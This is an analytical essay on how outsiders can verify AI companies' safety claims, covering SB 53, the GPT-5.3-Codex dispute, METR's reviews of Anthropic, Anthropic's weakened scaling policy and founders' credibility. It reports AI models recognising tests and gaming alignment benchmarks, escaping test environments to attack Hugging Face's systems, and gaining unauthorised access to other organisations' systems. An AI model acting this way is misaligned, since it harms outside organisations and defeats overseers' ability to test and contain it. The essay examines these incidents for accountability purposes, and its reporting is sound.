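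For a promise, the checker should save a dated copy, note exactly what would trigger it, and find out who can change it, which is usually the developer. The third version of Anthropic's safety framework dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, criticised this change and how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Withdrawing a promise openly is not misrepresentation, but people who joined or funded a company because of the promise still lose a commitment they relied on.

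Promises to a regulator are harder to withdraw. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI when they let it restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). The campaign thinks the most important is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. Outsiders can't see what directors considered, but an attorney general is much better placed than the public to ask for the board's papers.

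A company's claim that it followed a rule is about the past, so records can often settle it. As with Nate's orders, the checker should draw a random sample from the raw logs and see whether the safeguard acted each time. The sample has to cover every way people reach the model. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for the next eleven months, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations. A checker who sampled only customers' conversations could have missed this gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

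Outsiders can repeat a test if the developer lets them use the model, but they should also ask whether the test was hard enough to produce a result the developer would not want. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had completed, and METR could not set a limit without more hard tasks. A developer that reports "no sign of dangerous abilities" should therefore show that a dangerous model would have got a different result.

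A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra adds that training may have taught models to game the benchmarks companies use to measure alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. As with contamination, rerunning the benchmark would not expose this.

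Safety scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. A benchmark that tests whether a model rejects common misconceptions also measures general knowledge, so a more capable model tends to score higher even if its developer did no safety work. Presenting such a gain as progress on safety is called safetywashing.

One way to check for safetywashing is to compare many models' safety scores with their general ability scores. If the correlation between the two were 0.9, differences in general ability would account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in safety scores. Suppose a company's new model scores nine points higher on safety than its last one, and the trend across models predicts eight of those points from its greater ability. That leaves about one point for the company's safety work to explain, and even that may be noise. The benchmark could still be useful, because a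 chatbot that gives fewer wrong medical answers is safer for patients whatever the reason. But the company could not reasonably present the nine points as evidence that it had put more effort into safety.

No single observation can settle an overall judgement such as "the risk is low", so the checker has to find the narrower claims it rests on. For each claim, the checker has to ask what evidence supports it, and also ask which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

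### What SB 53 forbids

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has prohibited developers of the most advanced AI models from making certain misleading statements about safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) summarises the bill as it stood shortly before the governor signed it. The bill bars these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also bars those with more than $500 million in annual revenue from making such statements about whether they have carried out, or complied with, their safety frameworks.

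"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. A single incident counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. So a false claim that a chatbot is good for lonely teenagers would normally fall outside the law.

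SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Developers decide most of what goes into it, and can weaken it later if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A developer's statement does not count as false or misleading if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large.

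The same round of amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Developers may black out trade secrets in what they publish, and they submit their assessments of the risks from using models internally to a state office in confidence. The law therefore punishes some false statements, but companies still hold most of the evidence that would expose them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

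In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. If the accusation is true, OpenAI may have broken SB 53. The two sides disagree about only some of the claims behind the accusation.

OpenAI and the watchdog agree about the model's level of risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

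The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about what "high" risk requires. The framework provides for extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project reads this as applying to any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI says the safeguards are needed only when that risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. Calvin, the Encode lawyer, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode sponsored SB 53, so it has an interest in seeing the law enforced.

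OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagree about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which matters only if OpenAI's reading is correct. OpenAI said the model had not shown it, citing proxy tests (tests of something easier to measure) and the judgement of internal experts, but also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. That is a fair reason for doubt, but topping a benchmark shows only that a model beat its rivals, and the threshold in OpenAI's framework could be higher.

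The Midas Project and OpenAI do not seem to disagree about whether OpenAI applied the extra safeguards. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have applied them, and OpenAI answered that it did not have to.

The dispute therefore depends on what the framework's wording means. If the Midas Project reads it correctly, OpenAI broke the framework however autonomous the model was. OpenAI reads it differently, and under that reading it complied if its experts were right about the model's autonomy, a judgement outsiders cannot repeat.

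The claim of ambiguity may help OpenAI more against the charge of making false or misleading statements than against the charge of failing to comply with the framework. The good-faith exception, as the committee describes it, concerns such statements and would not obviously excuse a failure to comply.

Ambiguity is also a weak excuse for a company that wrote the rule and could have rewritten it before the release. Because OpenAI clarified the rule only when it released the product, a reader can't tell whether the company had always understood the rule that way or adopted the reading when it became convenient. Dated documents could show which. Minutes from 2025 showing that OpenAI's safety advisers applied the rule only to highly autonomous models would strongly support the company. An email from the week of the launch in which an employee asked how to avoid the safeguards would count strongly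 against it.

The California attorney general's office could demand such documents, but it told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Since then, neither a court nor the attorney general appears to have ruled publicly on the charge. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

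### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a detailed example of an overall judgement. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act on goals their developers did not intend) as low. It had rated this risk very low in February, as The Next Web notes.

Anthropic sets out eight numbered claims in support. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". The company bases this claim partly on its experience with earlier models and its tests of these models' alignment, which it says make such misalignment "unlikely". It also cites its experience with training designed to be adversarial and the particular training these models received, which it says make it "somewhat unlikely".

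Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model half the time. If their failures were independent, the chance that all four missed it would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If they all failed for the same reason, for instance because the model hid its aims whenever it suspected it was being watched, the chance would still be 50%. A reviewer therefore needs to know how far the checks share weaknesses, which a summary of their results may not show.

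*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is by three METR researchers who worked only from Anthropic's internal version, which included examples that the company had withheld from the public. They call their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument held together, but they could not tell from reading a report whether Anthropic had run each experiment properly or left out awkward results.

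Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

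It is consistent to accept the conclusion and reject much of the argument for it, because a model with limited capabilities may pose little risk even if its safeguards are weak. That reassurance holds only while capabilities stay limited, and the report covered only the period up to 15 July 2026. For later models, people need evidence about safeguards and alignment, which is where METR found the case weakest.

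Anthropic had the right to veto the review or black out any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking it. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers know it only because METR published a statement about redactions. If Anthropic had used its veto, the public might never have known that the review existed.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about a different risk, that AI could automate research and development (R&D) and speed up the creation of dangerous technology. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

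By November METR had much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The second finding may matter more for checking the company, because such a threshold is supposed to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

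The wider access came with more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts, who might have read it differently, cannot examine it. For the October review, METR saw rather little but published all its criticisms. Readers had to take more on trust in November, when METR saw a great deal.

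### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The allegations are in the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

The attorney general says OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments they could not escape. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorney general says OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It calls the company's assurances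 misleading and alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

Both assurances describe what the company was doing, so they are easier to test than a judgement about future risk. An engineer can test containment by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before every run. In an August letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its environment was isolated. Staff can test monitoring by staging a harmless escape without warning the people on duty and timing how long they take to notice. A company whose monitors took two days to respond should not claim that its testing is under constant oversight.

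Whether OpenAI misled anyone depends on its exact words, when it said them and what it knew at the time. Calling monitoring "robust" is close to puffery, but "constant" oversight is a factual claim that any gap in monitoring would disprove. If OpenAI reasonably believed that its environment was secure, its assurance was an honest error. Repeating the assurance after learning of other escapes would be much harder to defend. The obvious way to check would be to compare the records of the 80 or so incidents with a dated list of OpenAI's public statements.

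The state accuses OpenAI of withholding those details. It alleges that the company has answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

On the day of the suit, Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. The improvements may be real, but they would not show that its earlier assurances were accurate. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* quotes the company's August reply to the states' letter, which said that it took their questions seriously and was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers,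 overseen by a committee of its board.

The same month, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It had lobbied against the original bill a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who thought the change might protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. A duty to monitor would at least create records that someone else could check, if the law allowed it.

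Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, accusing them of deceptive trade practices for presenting ChatGPT as reliable and safe, including for teenagers, while knowing its dangers. The complaint also refers to shootings in which the suspects had reportedly consulted ChatGPT. According to the radio station WIXY, OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects to seek real-world support. Florida's case rests on consumer law, so the state does not need to show the catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires.

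### Scoring companies against their promises

An outsider can list all of a company's promises and calculate the share it has kept, instead of investigating one claim at a time. The result depends heavily on what goes on the list and how the scorer treats missing evidence.

Suppose a developer has made ten promises. Public documents show that it kept five and broke one, but the other four concern internal work outsiders can't see. Leaving out those four gives a score of 5 out of 6, or 83%. Counting them as broken gives 50%, and counting them as kept gives 90%. Publishing the range of 50% to 90% would be more honest than choosing one figure. A rival that made only two vague promises and kept both would score 100%, so a scorer should also grade how specific and demanding the promises are.

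Calvin and Amodei argued about Anthropic's record without an agreed list of promises to check. Calvin gave nine examples of conduct that he thought fitted badly with Anthropic's stated concern for safety, including the weakened framework and large deals for computing power. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei dismissed four of them as ordinary business, conceded that three could have been handled better, and replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting SB 53. Both lists can be accurate, but each man chose his examples after the event to support a conclusion. A scorer can reduce this problem by fixing the list of promises and the marking rules before looking at what the companies did, and by having two people mark each promise separately.

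Even a careful score would measure whether companies keep their promises, not whether their models are safe, because a developer that keeps all its promises can still cause a disaster they don't cover.

### Who does the checking

The companies, evaluators, auditors and officials who might check a safety claim differ in how much they can see and how freely they can report what they find.

| Who checks | Access | Independence from the developer |
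|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything it has recorded | None |
| An evaluator it pays or invites | Whatever it agrees to show, from one report to near-employee access | Partial, because the developer can end the arrangement |
| An independent auditor | Whatever the law or a contract guarantees | Strong, if someone else appoints the auditor and the developer cannot block the findings |
| A regulator | Whatever it can legally demand, possibly after a court fight | Strong, though it may lack staff or political support |

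Self-reports can contain serious admissions. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while preparing material for METR, the company discovered that the scan had missed some relevant records. Those records contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. If it had not been preparing material for an outside organisation, it might have continued to report three incidents in good faith.

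METR's access to Anthropic has since grown. Since 15 October, six of its staff have been able to use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The site also reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, as it did in November.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

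METR has twice publicly found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which counts against the idea that it endorses whatever the company says. But nobody can know how many criticisms an evaluator has softened to keep its access, and a company under more commercial pressure might be less tolerant of criticism. A check is independent if the company does not control its sample, method or publication. By that standard METR's work is still only partly independent, even though METR has probably seen more than any regulator.

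Developers' safety claims are easier to check when one evaluator examines several companies. The evaluator depends less on the goodwill of any one company, and a developer that refuses to share information its rivals have provided has to explain why. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

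Independent auditors could combine wide access with greater freedom to publish, but California dropped its plan to require them. Dozens of state attorneys general have asked AI companies to accept transparent third-party audits, according to *OpenAI Flags 'High' Cyber Risk as State AGs Warn Industry* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Their letter was mainly about chatbots that encourage delusions, and it was not binding. Regulators can compel companies to provide information, but California complained that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, which suggests that this can be slow.

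More access won't be enough if nobody agrees what to check. Cotra worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, since there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Each company currently decides for itself what "low risk" means, as it can with annual recurring revenue (ARR) but not with revenue. Developers could still publish some figures that auditors would know how to check, such as the share of test runs they monitored, the number of escapes they found, and the longest time their staff took to notice a drill.

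## How far a founder's record should affect trust in safety claims

The public will still have to take some safety claims on trust, no matter how much access auditors gain. For example, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's November review, so outsiders can't examine it.

If nobody outside a company can check a claim, people who believe it are trusting whoever made it. The natural way to judge that person is to see how many of their checkable claims were true. A founder who invented customers has therefore given people a reason to doubt the company's claims about its safeguards, even though customers and safeguards have little to do with each other.

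A founder's record of false claims can be a weak reason to distrust a safety claim. Outsiders may be able to check more of the claim than they realise, in which case they rely less on the founder's word. The claim may come from an engineer the founder has never met. A founder who lies about revenue may also be scrupulous about safety.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. "We take safety extremely seriously" is cheap talk, because a careless developer can say it as easily as a careful one. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a passenger tells a taxi driver where to go. But a developer often has a reason to lie about safety, since admitting that a safeguard is missing might delay a release or lose a customer.

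A costly signal is an action too expensive for someone who is bluffing. An expensive action doesn't qualify if it brings in more than it costs. Suppose a filter that blocks questions about weapons costs a developer $50 million a year, and the resulting reputation for safety brings in $80 million of extra profit. A developer that cared only about money would install the filter too. The public would be safer but would learn nothing about the developer's motives. If the filter brought in only $20 million, installing it would mean giving up $30 million, which such a developer would not do.

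Penalties for lying can also make safety claims more credible, but only if someone is likely to discover the lie. With a 1% chance of exposure, the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53 has an expected cost of $10,000. Damage to the company's reputation might cost far more.

When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in October 2026, he relied mainly on costly signals, including refusing to sell to companies based in China, delaying the release of its Mythos model and contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these actions were expensive, but thinks Anthropic had to take several of them for other reasons, which would make those actions weak evidence of its motives.

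Even a convincing costly signal is evidence of what a company cares about, not of whether a particular claim is true. Anthropic spent heavily on filters against biological weapons but left them off contractors' conversations for eleven months.

### How much a reputation is worth

Suppose outsiders think there is a 70% chance that a developer has a certain safeguard in place. The developer always says so when it does. When it doesn't, it claims the safeguard falsely with probability *d*. Once outsiders hear the claim, the probability that the safeguard is really there is

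0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3*d*)

The 0.7 covers the cases where the claim is true, and 0.3*d* covers those where it is false. If *d* is 0.1, the answer is 0.7 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.96. If *d* is 0.8, it is 0.7 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.74. Raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.8 therefore raises the chance that the claim is false from about 4% to about 26%.

If a developer always claims to have the safeguard, whether or not it exists, the claim leaves outsiders' estimate at 70%, where it started. Such a claim isn't evidence that the safeguard exists or that it is missing. However, the developer's record of lying may be a reason to start from a lower estimate, because a developer willing to pretend has less reason to build the safeguard. If outsiders start at 40% and *d* is 0.8, the claim raises their estimate only to about 45%.

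Suppose an independent evaluator runs a check that passes 90% of real safeguards and 10% of missing ones. If the less honest developer passes, the probability that its claim is true rises from 0.74 to (0.74 × 0.9) ÷ (0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1), or about 0.96. This one check raises the probability as much as a good reputation would have.

| Probability that the safeguard exists | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.8 |
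|---|---|---|
| After the claim | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| After the claim and a passed check | Over 0.99 | 0.96 |
| After the claim and a failed check | 0.72 | 0.24 |

Reputation matters most when the check fails. Outsiders who trust the developer will suspect a faulty test, while those who don't will suspect the developer. The resulting probability also depends on the quality of the check. If the developer chose which records the evaluator saw, and the check therefore passed half the cases where the safeguard was missing, a pass would raise the probability from 0.74 to only about 0.84.

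In practice nobody knows *d*, but the founder's record helps outsiders estimate it. Suppose that one founder in five is dishonest, with a *d* of 0.8, and that the rest have a *d* of 0.1. For a founder with no record, the average *d* is 0.24, and belief in the safeguard after the claim is about 0.91. If outsiders then learn that the founder once lied when the truth was embarrassing, the chance that the founder is dishonest rises from 20% to 67%, and belief in the safeguard falls to about 0.80. If the founder had admitted the truth instead, that chance would have fallen to 5%, and belief would have risen to about 0.94.

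A long record of accurate good news is poor evidence of a founder's honesty, because a dishonest founder would also have told the truth when it was flattering. The important evidence is how the founder behaved when the news was bad, and whether that news would have come out anyway.

### Whether dishonesty carries over

The calculation assumes that a founder who lies about one subject is roughly as likely to lie about another. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much behaviour depends on character and how much on the situation. Two groups of finance and accounting researchers have tested the question on people in business.

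Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, studied whether executives' private lives were related to the reliability of their companies' accounts. They found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud, but those who owned expensive luxury goods were not. This suggests that not every unattractive trait should be treated as a sign of dishonesty.

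A leader can apparently make a company less reliable without personally lying. Davidson and colleagues found that under chief executives who spent on luxuries, other insiders were more likely to commit fraud and to make honest accounting errors, and the risk grew during the executive's tenure. These companies were also more likely to give executives share-based incentives to misreport, and their boards' monitoring tended to weaken.

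The other group used customer data that hackers leaked in 2015 from Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people seeking affairs. The data covered 36 million accounts, including about a million paying users in the United States, according to UT Austin's *Marital Infidelity and Professional Misconduct Linked, Study Shows*. In *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings*, Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) looked for police officers, financial advisers, defendants in white-collar cases and senior executives among the users. Financial advisers with a history of professional misconduct were twice as likely to have used the site, and so were people the SEC had accused of white-collar offences.

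An earlier draft, *Do Personal Ethics Influence Corporate Ethics?* (2016), reports that companies whose chief executive or finance chief used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in two forms of corporate misconduct. A wide range of differences between regions, companies and executives did not explain the link. The user list was also secret until the hack, so regulators who brought cases before then could not have singled out people for being on it. Davidson's group can't rule out that kind of targeting as easily, because legal records are often public and might themselves attract scrutiny.

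An investor can infer little about one person from "twice as likely". Suppose that 5% of financial advisers commit misconduct, and that 4% of those advisers used the site, compared with 2% of the others. About 9.5% of the site's users would then have committed misconduct, against 4.9% of non-users, so about nine in ten users would have done nothing wrong at work.

Similarly, in the safeguard example, doubling *d* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers belief in the claim from 0.96 to 0.92. That drop is worth knowing about, but it would rarely change a decision by itself.

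These studies also measure detected misconduct, not how often people lie, and neither looks at what founders of AI companies say about safety. Past misconduct is probably a better guide to later misconduct when the two settings are alike. Kubient's founder, who invented the results of product tests, would be a much worse source on the results of a safety test than an executive who had once had an affair. This is an inference from the similarity between product tests and safety tests, and the research doesn't measure how much that similarity matters.

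### Sam Altman and the Musk trial

OpenAI's board made an accusation of this closer kind in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI, which published only a summary. According to that summary, the board had lost trust in Altman, but his conduct did not require his removal, and the board had not dismissed him over concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The summary doesn't let outsiders check whether the statements that troubled the directors were true.

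In the spring of 2026, a jury in Oakland heard evidence about Altman's honesty in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and his deputy of breaking an agreement to keep it a nonprofit. While questioning Altman, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to people. Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings.

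Eight is a lot of people to call someone a liar, but an opposing lawyer gathered their comments. If a chief executive has worked closely with 200 people, and 4% of any demanding boss's colleagues would call that boss a liar, a lawyer who looked hard enough would find eight. Achiam's testimony could be biased the other way because he works for the company, and he could speak only for himself. The most informative references would come from a random sample of former colleagues, just as a start-up's would come from a random sample of its customers.

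A dated statement by Altman and a document showing that he knew it was false would be even better evidence. General accusations of dishonesty are hard to weigh, because some people call it lying when a boss changes his mind.

The verdict did not resolve any of this. After about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits of the complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he planned to appeal. The trial therefore can't be cited as proof of whether Altman lied.

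OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's side had resorted to "character assassination" instead of showing evidence, according to Devdiscourse's copy of the same article. The objection is a good one when the evidence is available, because a liar can give a valid argument, and people who can examine it don't need to know who made it. Whether OpenAI broke an agreement with Musk, for example, depends mainly on what the two sides agreed.

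A founder's record matters more when outsiders have to take a safety claim on trust than when they can check it themselves. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI made both kinds of claim. Anyone can test its interpretation of its safety framework by reading the document, but outsiders have to trust its experts' judgement of the model's autonomy. A record of candour or evasion is relevant to whether they should, but Altman's own record matters only as far as he could influence what the experts concluded or what the company published.

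Investors seem to reason similarly. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer quoted by The Standard, said institutional investors reading the transcript would be doing "their own credibility analysis on Altman" before buying shares.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier and about pausing

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who said Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Critics now accuse Anthropic's leaders of breaking their own assurances.

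One assurance was that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, meaning it would not release models more capable than anyone else's. Ruben Bloom, one of the critics, says employees told him in 2022 that he should worry less about the company because it "commits to not push the frontier". Anthropic's models later became some of the most capable in the world. The blogger Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had the same impression as Bloom, that people made career decisions because of it, and that he saw no sign of anyone at the company correcting it.

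Nobody has produced a published promise. Even Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's harshest critics, says that the evidence is largely private and therefore ambiguous to outsiders. Amodei's recent account of the company's strategy also counts against the claim that there was a promise. He said in October that Anthropic could raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier, and called this a lesson he had "learned repeatedly". But he may have learned it after 2022, in which case the plan changed and the people who relied on the earlier version would have wanted to be told.

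The evidence about pausing is much better, because Anthropic put its position in writing. Its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay new releases, or both, if it could not meet its own safety requirements. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

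Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, split the old commitments into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also kept some commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions.

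Earlier versions of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. Mowshowitz objects that the new policy goes further by allowing Anthropic to be the first to reach that level.

### Whether the change was dishonest

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, makes the fullest case for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. He had expected large revisions from the start, and thinks that treating every loosening as dishonourable discourages companies from admitting mistakes. He also accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

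Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that the old policy made honesty harder. If Anthropic had announced that a model had passed one of the higher danger thresholds, the policy would have required a ruinous slowdown. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not passed, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also gives this incentive as one of the two main justifications for the change. In the safeguard example, a heavy penalty for telling the truth would tend to raise *d*. A company may describe its models more accurately if it can admit that one is dangerous without having to stop work.

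But the penalty was also the reason people trusted the promise. Mowshowitz argues that the threat of public embarrassment gave the commitments force, and that Karnofsky now treats the embarrassment as a reason to drop them. Karnofsky acknowledges that regulators may conclude that companies' safety recommendations are "just cheap talk". He thinks it is mostly true that companies do not plan to follow the recommendations unilaterally, so regulators may as well know.

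Anthropic changed the policy openly, so whether it misled anyone depends on what it led people to believe before 2026 and whether its leaders knew those beliefs were false. In a reply to Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, Habryka writes that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. He also quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

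Hubinger replies that he was answering the complaint that the policy did not say where the lines were, and that he never claimed the lines could not move. That is a fair reading of the exchange, but a critic who asked when Anthropic would pause presumably also wanted to know whether it would. Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause, and if he meant it, he was mistaken rather than dishonest.

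Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes more. He says much of the first policy's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this "pretty poor judgement" and includes himself in the criticism, but maintains that Anthropic follows its current published policies. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denies that the company has made "any kind of U-turn", but that is hard to reconcile with the text of the two policies.

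Thomas says that many staff could see early discussions of something like the new policy in January 2025, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year when it took effect. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic published a version of its existing policy that it still described as a public commitment. The company could have been discussing a change without having decided on one, and Mowshowitz says the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release. Still, someone who took a job at Anthropic in the summer of 2025 because of the commitment might reasonably feel that the company had left something out.

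Karnofsky has asked critics to say who promised what and who made important decisions because of it, and says he has seen surprisingly few specifics. Dated messages from recruiters and pitch documents from any fundraising in which Anthropic cited the policy would help to answer him.

On the public evidence, Anthropic let people believe in a firmer promise than it was prepared to keep, and some of its employees encouraged that belief, though the evidence doesn't show that its leaders planned to break the promise when they made it. Readers should therefore give much less weight to Anthropic's promises to make large sacrifices. The episode is a weaker reason to doubt its reports of present facts, some of which have embarrassed the company, such as its report of a gap in its biological filters.

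### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a much harsher verdict. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that served its own interests. The signatories also object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

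*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's announcement gives the February policy change as an example of a weakened pledge. "Quietly" describes that change poorly, because Anthropic announced it, stated in the policy's introduction that it departed from the previous version, and let the employee responsible defend it at length in public.

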